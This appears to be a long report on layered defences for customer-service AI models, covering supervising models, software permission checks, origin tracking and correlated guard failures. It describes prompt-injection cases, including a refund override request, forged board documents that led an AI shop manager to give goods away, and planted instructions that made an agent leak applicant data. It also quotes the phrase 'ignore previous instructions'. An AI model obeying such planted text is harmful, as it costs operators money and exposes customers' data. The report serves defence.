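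Some developers disagree. Microsoft (2025) calls the move to systems of several agents "a strategic imperative" for organisations that want to use AI at scale, and recommends specialised agents coordinated by a central one. But it recommends dividing the work because a single assistant can have too many subjects to cover, which has little to do with manipulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI's advice to keep systems simple mainly concerns splitting one task among several models. For safety checks, both companies lean towards separation. Anthropic reports that having one model answer while another screens the request tends to work better than having a single call do both. A later Anthropic article gives conflict between roles as a reason to separate them, since a support agent needs patience and empathy while a compliance checker needs to follow rules rigidly. OpenAI warns that a single guardrail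 is unlikely to give enough protection, and advises operators to start with known risks and add guardrails as they find new weaknesses.

An operator who cites the simplicity rule against any second model is therefore applying it too broadly. The token figure doesn't apply well either. Anthropic attributes the extra use to agents that copy context to each other, exchange messages and summarise their work at each handover. A check that reads the conversation once and returns a pass or a fail only needs the context copied. The rule does put the burden of proof on the shop, which should have to show, on its own test cases, that a supervising model stops something the assistant lets through. The shop should also try simpler fixes first. If the assistant keeps accepting phone promises as authority for a refund, adding one sentence to its instructions might quickly solve the problem.

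### What each added check costs

GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. GDS attributes this to its preference for accuracy and to newer models that are more powerful but slower. It has not published how much of that time is spent on checks. Users found the wait acceptable, but their satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers.

The checks do cause one delay, however fast they run. Many assistants show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which makes the wait feel shorter. Users liked this when the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested it. But GOV.UK Chat releases an answer only after it has passed the output check, and GDS expects that changing this would require redesigning some of its guardrails, which it calls a substantial piece of work. Classifiers like those of Sharma and colleagues score an answer as the assistant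 produces it, so an operator can check answers and still show them early. These classifiers are harder to build than a single prompt for checking a finished answer.

A supervising model also needs upkeep, which is easier to overlook. British government teams are supposed to publish their source code, but the Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains why the chat team withheld some of its own. Jailbreak testing had shown that a copy of the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, and some prompts contained inflammatory examples of how the assistant should not behave. The team therefore published most of the code and moved the prompts and sensitive settings into a private package. These came to about 80 kilobytes, which would be something like 13,000 words of plain English text. Developers now have to install an extra component, edits are harder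 to make and test, and somebody has to keep the public and private parts in step. Part of this burden comes from the assistant's own prompts and would exist without any checks, but every supervising model adds more text to keep secret and up to date.

A shop that adds a second model must also decide in advance whether the assistant stops answering or carries on unchecked when that model is unavailable. If the assistant stops, a fault in the second model shuts down the whole service. If it carries on, anyone who notices the fault can try to manipulate the assistant while it is unchecked.

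A second model can also refuse legitimate requests. When GDS adopted its output check, the team singled out false positives as something to watch, because they would restrict what the assistant could do for ordinary people. GDS has not published a false-positive rate. The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope, but that figure doesn't reveal the rate, because the other 12% can include ambiguous questions and gaps in the guidance. Simple software makes this kind of mistake too. Someone who pastes in a phone number to ask whether it really belongs to the tax office will presumably have the question rejected, because the pattern check rejects any question that contains a phone number.

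### Spending the money on testing and monitoring

GDS raised the share of answers that its assessors rate as accurate from 76% to 90%. The other 10% are often incomplete rather than false, because an answer must meet all the standards of published guidance to count as accurate. A person asking about childcare is far more likely to get an incomplete answer than to be harmed by someone else's jailbreak. An operator with the same figures and some spare money could reasonably spend it on improving answers rather than on a second model. GDS has not published its budget or given this as a reason for limiting its checks, so this part of the argument is an inference from its results.

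The Government Digital Service's testing has three parts. Automated tests score each change against questions with known answers, often using another model as the judge. Experts read real conversations, and red teams attack the system. Software monitors the live service and flags possible problems for people to review. In the first pilot alone, the team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. The service particularly emphasises reading the outputs as well as the scores, and abandoning changes that don't work.

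Testing helps an operator decide whether to buy a second model, though it uses money that could go towards one. Red-teaming led GDS to add its output check and to keep its prompts private. A shop that bought a supervising model before testing might pay for protection against attacks its assistant already refuses, and still miss an attack that works.

Monitoring finds problems only after they have happened. If GOV.UK Chat produces something offensive, the damage is limited to embarrassment, and staff can read the log and change the instructions. If the shop's assistant has sent £240 to a stranger, reading the log doesn't recover the money. OpenAI recommends that a person oversee sensitive or irreversible actions, including large refunds and payments, until the operator has grounds to trust the agent. It also suggests passing a conversation to a person after a set number of failed attempts.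 A shop with only a handful of large refunds a day could have staff approve each one and do without a second model. With several hundred a day, waiting for approval would delay refunds, and staff might start approving them without reading.

### When the assistant's job changes

All of these reasons depend on what the assistant does now, and operators rarely leave an assistant unchanged. In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat was on trial in the app, limited to 2,000 users and four weeks. GDS opened it to all users of the app without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026). GDS also plans to test it across the GOV.UK website.

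More users raise the risk even if nothing else changes. The pilots had about 19 jailbreak attempts for every 1,000 questions, if each attempt was a single question. At that rate, a million questions would include about 19,000 attempts. If 0.6% of them succeeded, a rate the pilot results don't exclude, there would be more than 100 successful jailbreaks. The operator may still be able to accept that for an assistant that only writes text.

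New powers matter more, because an assistant that could renew a licence or change an address would do more than restate public information, and a person who manipulated it might harm somebody else. Cummings (2026) announced in *GOV.UK app* a test that would let people see their driver and vehicle records in the app. GDS was also exploring agents that help users complete tasks. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* describes another planned assistant, which would give jobseekers personal guidance. None of this means that GOV.UK Chat can already read anyone's records or act for them.

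A decision to leave the layer out, or to keep it minimal, needs a written condition for reopening it. The GDS record of July 2024 gives a reason for tolerating some bad answers that the output check misses, which is that the tool was "in a closed pilot". That reason no longer applied once the pilot stopped being closed, but the record sets no date or event for reviewing the decision. Published records can also be out of date. In June 2026, a month after the launch, the transparency record still described a trial limited to 2,000 people.

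The shop's note could be a few lines long. It could state that the assistant has no supervising model because it answers from the help pages and has no access to orders or payments. The shop will review this decision before it lets the assistant open customers' records, read documents that customers send or use any tool that changes something. It will also do so if staff find a successful manipulation in the logs or the number of daily conversations doubles. One named person should be responsible for the note and have the authority to hold back a new feature until the review is done, because the colleague who connects the refund tool may never have read the note.

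## The case for fixed limits on what the assistant can do

Once the shop connects the refund tool, a customer who persuades the assistant can take money. Supporters of fixed limits assume that some customers will succeed, and they expect some to get past a supervising model too, because it is also a language model reading text that a stranger wrote. They therefore want ordinary software to enforce the most important rules, to limit the damage a misled assistant can do.

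Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the case for fixed limits in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, so that the database never runs what a visitor typed. Language models don't separate the two, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the assistant's tools allow, and to limit those tools with safeguards that are not language models. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model.

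He also recommends a rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop's customer may ask for a refund but can't grant one, so the assistant shouldn't be able to grant one while it is reading her messages. It can submit a request and leave the decision to other software.

### A permission check on each action

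Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a refund assistant much like the shop's. A customer with a $149 order tells it to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. Saboo and Dong say that adding "Never refund more than the order total" to the assistant's instructions would not be enough, because a prompt injection or a model update could undo it. They put the limit in software outside the model.

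At the shop, such a check would work like this:

1. The assistant proposes a refund by giving an order number and an amount.
2. Software intercepts the proposal before any money moves.
3. The software looks up the order's owner, price, purchase date and return status in the shop's own records.
4. It compares these facts with the rules, then allows the payment, blocks it or holds it for a member of staff.
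5. If it blocks the payment, it tells the assistant why, and the conversation continues.

The shop needs limits on totals as well, since a £100 limit on each payment does not stop 50 payments of £100.

The rules can be short. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which writes its policies in a language for machine-checked proofs, covers the 16 tools of a simulated shop with 17 rules in 97 lines. The rules require, among other things, that the customer has logged in, owns the order, and has confirmed the change, and that the order has arrived before she can return it. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), the assistant tried to refund a gift-card purchase to a credit card. The software dropped the request and returned the reason, so the assistant could correct the request.

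*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on 114 simulated retail tasks with three leading models. The assistants completed 86.3% of trials without the check and 87.4% with it. On tasks where the software blocked at least one action, success rose by about 8 percentage points, presumably because the assistants used the reasons for the block to correct their mistakes. Each check typically took less than a millisecond, compared with about 22 milliseconds for the advising guard that Huang and colleagues measured. Because the tasks were ordinary customer service, the results are better evidence about preventing mistakes than about resisting attackers.

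The software still has to contain the right rule. Saboo and Dong's demonstration code blocks messages that contain suspicious phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". The printed list does not match their own sample attack, which says "Ignore all previous instructions". David C warns against such lists because attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways. The demonstration also checks payments and would stop a simple $10,000 update. But this check only looks for the text "149.00" somewhere in the database command, so a command that paid $10,000 and mentioned 149.00 elsewhere would pass. A proper check would read the amount as a number and compare it with the order.

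Blocked payments are also useful evidence. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it works. If one customer's conversation produces six blocked refunds, staff should probably read it.

### Tracking where data came from

A permission check can approve a bad payment if someone feeds it false facts. Suppose the shop's software took the purchase date from the assistant, and the assistant took it from a receipt that the customer had altered. The payment would pass. Data-origin tracking labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label as the data moves through the system. Palumbo and colleagues call data from untrusted sources "tainted" and define the label with two rules:

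tainted(e) if e is untrusted input

tainted(e) if e depends on e′, and tainted(e′)

The second rule applies repeatedly, so if the assistant summarises the receipt and then takes a date from the summary, the date is tainted too. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that uses such labels, in which software must refuse to send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. The shop could apply the same policy to the purchase date and the return status. The order number can come from the customer, because the software can check that she owns the order.

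How strictly to apply the labels is a difficult choice. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the material that the assistant reads. The stricter policy blocks any consequential action once the assistant has read untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. The assistant was GPT-4o, an older model, and every configuration also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The last column leaves out attacks that the software blocked completely:

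| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Stricter policy | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Policy on each action | 62.5% | 0.2% |

The stricter policy would be useless at a refund desk, because every conversation there contains a customer's words. Even the looser policy stopped the assistant from finishing about a fifth of the AgentDojo tasks, a much larger share than in the retail test. Many AgentDojo tasks require the assistant to act on something it has just read, while a refund depends mostly on the shop's own records.

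CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds origin tracking into the assistant itself. The NCSC's advice cites it as one of the first major works on preventing prompt injection through design. CaMeL uses two models. The first turns the user's request into a short program and never reads emails, web pages or other outside text. The second extracts what the program needs from that text, such as a date, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks the rules at every tool call. A planted instruction can make the second model return a wrong date but cannot add a payment to the program.

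Writing the program in advance makes some tasks harder, because the first model has to plan for results it cannot see. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger drop when several agents worked together and each ran CaMeL. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

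Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2% on average, on a version of AgentDojo for several agents. But nearly all the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. An operator with a strong assistant could therefore accept all of CaMeL's drawbacks and gain very little protection on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks were a fixed set and that stronger, adaptive ones might still get through.

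The few attacks that beat CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. One agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent summarized it in a message asking a third agent to notify a colleague. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Passing the summary separately, as data that the third agent's planning model never reads, stopped all these attacks. A shop that has one agent read receipts and another issue refunds would need the same separation.

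CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest, but a shop handling refunds cannot assume this. The shop could write the program itself instead of having a model derive it from the customer's request, because every refund follows the same few steps: find the order, check the return, check the refund limits, and pay the original card. The customer's messages would then supply only an order number and a reason.

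### Approval by a person

Some payments need judgement, so the software can pause them until a person decides. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how to do this for an agent that acts by writing code. Software scans the code before it runs and, if it finds a call to a sensitive tool, stops and waits for approval.

In an example from *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), the software blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. That user is spending her own money, but a customer at the shop would happily confirm her own refund, so a member of staff has to confirm it.

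The shop might pay refunds of up to £100 automatically if they meet the rules, send those between £100 and £300 to staff, and block anything larger. The £240 coat refund would go to a staff member, who could ask colleagues whether anyone had promised it. The approval screen should show the amount, dates and return status from the shop's records. If it showed only the assistant's summary, a customer who had misled the assistant could mislead the staff member too.

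### A test with the model outside the trusted part

Aljumaily and colleagues tested permission checks, assuming that the model might propose any action. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools were for reading, and seven could change something, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or adjusting industrial equipment. In each attack, the model read a document or message containing a planted instruction. A separate program then judged whether any action went beyond what the user had asked for.

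The strongest policy gave the model permissions for one task only. If the user asked for a report in a particular file, the model could write only to that file. The policy also restricted where confidential data could go. In the shop example, such a policy might allow a refund of up to £80 on order 5512, to the original card.

The researchers ran two small, freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks for each defence. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal:

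| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the instructions | 65% | 55% |
| Outside text marked, plus a detector model | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careful checks on each tool's inputs | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for one task only | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Task permissions, marking and detector | 0% | 0% |

With task permissions in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacks and the larger one in 84%. The software stopped nearly all of these proposals, letting through 2 of 156 attacks on the smaller model and 12 of 156 on the larger.

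All 14 came from the same task. The user had asked for a report on pressure readings, and the planted instruction was to put a false statement in it. The user had authorised the report, and the software could check which file the model wrote to but not whether the contents were true. If the researchers spread the attacks evenly, each task had 12, so the larger model wrote the false report every time. The policy's failures therefore depended on which actions it permitted, and a more obedient model only made them more frequent.

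The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without the policy. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with the policy, because the software blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted by mistake.

These results are less general than they look. The permissions matched the list that the judging program used to decide what was authorised, so the low failure rate on most tasks was partly a result of the study's design. The researchers wrote all 13 tasks and used a fixed set of attacks. Both models are much weaker than the strongest current ones, and the study cannot show how often those would propose a bad action. The explanation for the 14 failures is more likely to generalise, because it depends on what software can check and not on the model.

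The study's results on human approval and data-origin tracking come entirely from simulation. The simulated reviewer caught a bad request with this probability:

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of harmless requests per task that reach the reviewer, and k counts earlier attempts and requests. If L is 0.5, the reviewer catches about 77% of bad requests at first but only 37% after ten earlier ones. With no permission check, a fully compromised model that kept requesting approval got a severe action approved in every simulated run. Allowing only one approval request per run cut that to 17% of runs. With task permissions, no severe action got through. Aljumaily and colleagues chose the formula and did not measure real staff, so the percentages mean little for a shop. But any reviewer who sometimes misses bad requests will eventually approve one if the assistant can keep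 submitting them. The shop could easily allow one request per order and refuse the rest automatically.

### What fixed limits miss

Fixed limits do little when the harm lies in the words of a reply. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo test, the attacks that still succeeded after the software had blocked bad actions worked through the assistant's final answer, which the software did not check. The shop's assistant could still promise the customer £240 in writing. A spending cap or an approval step would not help with GOV.UK Chat, because there would be no spending or actions to limit. Software can stop an assistant from repeating other customers' records by keeping them out of its reach, but it can't reliably tell whether a reply contains an apology or a promise.

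Fixed limits also fail to stop a permitted action taken for a bad reason, as with the false pressure report. The shop faces this problem when the customer says the courier lost the £80 coat. If the rule requires a warehouse scan, the software can enforce it, but an honest customer whose parcel went missing gets nothing. If the rule accepts a courier's slip, CaMeL's second model could read the photograph of the slip and return a yes or no. Origin tracking would label that answer as untrusted, and the shop would still have to decide whether to pay the customer based on it.

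Fixed rules are hard to write for an assistant that does many different jobs. Díaz and colleagues note that a rule can block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in a situation its writers did not foresee. For example, an assistant that reads a document and then sends an email may be sharing a summary as asked or leaking a secret. A language model can translate a written policy into software rules, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may omit or distort a condition. People must therefore check the rules, because the software will enforce any mistakes in them.

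### Combining the two kinds of layer

Most defenders of fixed limits would still allow supervising models. Díaz and colleagues describe Google's approach as a hybrid, in which software sets hard limits and models handle context that fixed rules cannot capture. They consider models alone inadequate for critical or irreversible actions, because a new kind of attack can still get past them.

The last row of Aljumaily and colleagues' table gives this some support, because no attack passed the combined layers with either model. But with the larger model, marking and the detector alone had already stopped every attack, so the permissions made no measurable difference. The combination helped the smaller model, for which each layer alone had let some attacks through, but it also cut that model's completion of harmless tasks to 44%, from 71% with permissions alone. Zero successes in 156 attempts is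 compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and the attackers never adapted to the detector.

At the refund desk, software would enforce the rules on amount, date and destination, and staff would decide the exceptions. A supervising model could check replies for promises and read the courier's slip, and the £100 limit would cap the loss if the model made a mistake. Aljumaily and colleagues advise keeping the layers independent, so that one still works when another fails. The shop should therefore not raise the limit or skip the approval step because the supervising model found no problem.

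## Does the second model fail when the first one does?

Two layers are independent only if one tends to work when the other fails. A spending cap usually does, but a second language model may not, because a message that misled the assistant could mislead the second model too. The three positions differ over this risk. People who want a supervising model expect it to catch manipulation attempts that get past the assistant, while people who would leave it out or rely on fixed limits doubt that it will catch enough of them.

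Suppose the shop's assistant gives in to 5% of manipulation attempts, and the supervising model misses 5% of attempts. The result depends on how far the two groups overlap:

share that gets through = share that fools the assistant × share of those that the supervising model misses

If the failures are independent, the supervising model misses 5% of the attempts that fooled the assistant, just as it misses 5% of the rest. Then 0.25% get through. If it misses 60% of the attempts that fooled the assistant, 3% get through, which is twelve times as many. At 20 attempts a day, the shop would have 7,300 a year:

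| | Attempts that succeed | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 5% | 365 |
| Supervising model added, independent failures | 0.25% | 18 |
| Supervising model added, 60% overlap | 3% | 219 |

The supervising model detects 95% of attempts in both of the lower rows. With the 60% overlap, it misses five of every 100 attempts, of which three also fooled the assistant and two were refused by it. A shop that tested the supervising model by itself would measure 95% and could not tell which row it was in.

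### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that develops AI-run businesses, have run a real shop with one AI supervising another. A version of Claude named Claudius ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, setting prices, finding suppliers and dealing with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because staff enjoyed talking it into selling things at a loss, especially tungsten cubes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase.

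Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models and gave it a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets and discussed strategy with Claudius in a private chat channel. In one message, Seymour Cash required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep margins at 50% or higher. Anthropic hoped the manager would stop Claudius from giving discounts and free goods to anyone who asked.

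Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked to treat customers leniently, the manager approved about eight times as many requests as it refused. It refused over 100, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both gave up all the revenue, whereas a discount gives up only part.

Some of those customers may have deserved a refund, so the approval ratio does not measure how many decisions were wrong. Claudius and the manager more clearly failed together when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager's approval added no protection, because both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

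Anthropic concluded that the manager had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, as might be expected, since both ran on the same model. It also suspects that training models to be helpful made them decide like a friend who wants to be nice. The shop became profitable, with steady weekly gains from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic says this may have happened in spite of the manager.

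It gives more credit to procedures. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It could also see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Its quoted prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. Most of these procedures were still instructions to a language model, but Anthropic kept one fixed limit by giving Claudius no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to make every purchase.

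Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to manipulate the shop. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists had access. An older model without a manager was soon giving everything away. The newer model, supervised by the manager, refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Then a reporter gave Claudius forged documents about a supposed board decision to suspend the manager's powers and end sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the manager, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

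A manager built on another company's model might have made the same mistake. The false decision came from a colleague the manager worked with every day, and nothing in Stern's account suggests that the manager had an independent record to check. Anthropic and Andon Labs instead attributed Claudius's behaviour to its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filling up, which made it lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that this version of the model had fewer guardrails than the one it offers to the public.

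Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during these uncontrolled trials, so it is unclear how much of the fall in discounts was due to the manager. Anthropic did not report trying a manager built on a different model, so the explanation about shared blind spots is plausible but untested. The manager's job was to improve the business, not to look for manipulation, and Anthropic added no classifiers against jailbreaks. A supervising model that only had to compare each refund with written rules might have done much better.

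### How often models make the same mistakes

Controlled studies have compared far more models than Anthropic's shop did, but mostly on exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

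| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% in this table is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the shop's arithmetic is how often the second model is wrong when the first is. The table's figure still matters for supervision, because a checker that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to flag it. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, each marker overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

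Models from the same company shared more mistakes than unrelated ones, by about 7 percentage points on the leaderboard with 349 models and 2 points on the other. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

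Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackled a difficulty with measuring similarity, which is that two accurate models agree often just by being right. If each independently answers 90% of questions correctly, both will be right on 81%. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

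Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than that, and a higher score means that their mistakes overlap more.

Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this was deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

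Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. A shop that upgrades both its models could therefore increase the overlap between their failures, but the upgrade could still be worthwhile. If each model failed on only 1% of attempts and they shared 80% of those failures, 0.8% of attempts would get through, compared with 3% in the earlier example.

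Neither study involved anyone trying to manipulate a model, and two models that share a gap in chemistry knowledge may not both be swayed by a sad story. Still, the studies give reason not to multiply two separately measured failure rates, because doing so assumes that the models fail independently.

### A test of guards on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested that assumption on safety checks, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The checks should have blocked 560 of them. Four language models judged each action from its text alone. Three were Claude models, and the fourth is recorded as GPT-5.5. Yang also ran 174 rules, written in ordinary software, that check the text for dangerous patterns.

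The table is calculated from Yang's counts for the Claude models and the rules. The last column is the figure that the shop's arithmetic needs:

| Check that missed a case | Other check | Other check's miss rate overall | Its miss rate on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Opus | 10.5% | 49% |
| Haiku | Sonnet | 17.0% | 73% |
| Opus | Sonnet | 17.0% | 83% |
| Haiku | Pattern rules | 13.4% | 15% |
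| Opus | Pattern rules | 13.4% | 12% |
| Sonnet | Pattern rules | 13.4% | 11% |

When one Claude model missed a dangerous action, another was roughly four to five times as likely as usual to miss it too. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. The rules were about as likely to miss an action that a Claude model had missed as any other.

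Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(share missed by all the checks) / ln(typical miss rate of one check)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. In the shop's example it is 5%, so a joint rate of 0.25% gives two layers and a joint rate of 3% gives about 1.2. Yang's pairs of language models gave 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules paired with one model gave 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if the check referred it to a person instead of blocking it. A shop whose staff review the refunds it holds could reasonably count referrals as catches, which would make the gap between the two kinds of pair less clear.

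Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang retested most of the actions with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When this model was paired with GPT-5.5, the pair was worth only 1.26 layers, well within the range for two Claude models.

A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but a group of three judges already stopped every additional action those rules caught. An organization comparing two supervising models therefore has reason not to choose on detection rate alone.

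Yang compares guards with other guards, so the study does not measure how often a guard fails on messages that have already persuaded an assistant. No attacker adapted to the checks. The pattern rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set they were not written for. On a set from another research team, where every check missed most cases, the misses of the rules and a language model were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang therefore reports finding no overlap between rules and models in the main test but does not claim to have proved independence.

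### When the case itself is hard

Two checks can miss the same cases because those cases are hard. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the extra overlap between judges, depending on how it was measured.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separated the difficulty of requests from the similarity of safeguards by first attacking an assistant that had no safeguards. They ran the same automated attack several times on 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, even though there was no safeguard to cause it. They then attacked seven safeguards separately, and no pair was detectably more correlated than that. When they excluded one unusually strong safeguard, controlling for how easily each request had succeeded against the unprotected assistant removed 71% of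 the correlation.

That assistant was Vicuna, an old and weakly protected model. On a better-protected one, difficulty explained only 34%, so the proportion is probably different for a current assistant. But the distinction is still useful to the shop, because if both its models believe the customer's story about the phone promise, the reason may be that any model would have to guess from the same words, rather than that the two share a weakness.

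### Ways to reduce the overlap

**A different model** is the easiest change for many operators, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models from one company share more mistakes, while Yang found almost no benefit from mixing companies. A different model may still be harder to manipulate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a public competition in which

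 attackers planted instructions for AI agents to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in to 8.5% of attempts and Kimi K2 to 4.8%, although the two score about the same on a hard science exam, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave in to 0.5%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) attributes such gaps more to a model's family and training than to its general ability. The shop should therefore choose a supervising model on its record against manipulation. The competition didn't measure whether the same attack fools two models at once.

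There is better evidence for giving the supervising model different information. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action had taken place. Models were more lenient in the follow-up, especially towards their own work. In one test, they were five times as likely in the follow-up to approve code written under the influence of a planted instruction. In another, models rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% to 92% of the time when rating their own code in the original conversation.

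Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor letting it reason more made much difference. Moving the material to a fresh conversation largely avoided the problem, and an operator that uses one model for several roles, as GOV.UK Chat appears to, can do this easily. But this only removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. Anthropic's AI manager ran separately from Claudius and still approved most of Claudius's requests.

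A supervising model benefits more from facts the customer did not supply. The action check in the coat example never read the birthday story, so the story could not influence it. In the newsroom, a manager that could look up the real board members might have rejected the forged decision.

Giving the second model a narrower task may also help. The strong guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study was a separate model trained only to classify messages and replies against a safety policy. The researchers tested every safeguard on the same 800 adversarial prompts. About 588 of them drew a harmful answer from the unguarded assistant, and only about 11 did with the guard in place. The guard missed roughly 2% of the prompts that had worked without it, far below the 60% in the shop's example.

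That result comes from one run against an old assistant, and the guard differed from the assistant in its training as well as its task. The guard cut the success rate of the original attack from 74% to 3%, but 19% of attacks written and revised by another language model succeeded. When the six weaker safeguards were combined, 57% of attacks got through, more than the 47% that Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

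A check that does not interpret language is the most clearly separate from the assistant. The shop's refund cap stays the same however sad the story is, and Yang's pattern rules overlapped little with the models even though both read the same text. But ordinary software can still fail along with the assistant if it gets its facts from the assistant, as with the altered receipt.

The shop can measure the overlap by testing its assistant with the supervising model off and then on. The test counts only the attempts that worked against the assistant alone, and the share of these that the supervising model misses would replace the 60% in the arithmetic. The testers need a reasonable number of such attempts, because a supervising model that catches all of 30 could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. If the assistant is strong, testers may have to try hundreds of times to find 30 attempts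 that work.

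## What supervising models catch and cost on fixed tests

An operator choosing a supervising model will probably start with published tests, since trying dozens of products on its own assistant would be slow. Most of these tests are fixed, which means every model gets the same list of prompts and nobody rewords a prompt after it fails. This makes the models easy to compare. Some recent tests measure delay and price as well as detection.

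### Security, efficiency and utility

In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose judging a guard on three measures together, namely how well it stops attacks (security), how little delay and computer memory it adds (efficiency), and how rarely it stops harmless requests (utility). They argue that most evaluations had concentrated on security and often overlooked the other two.

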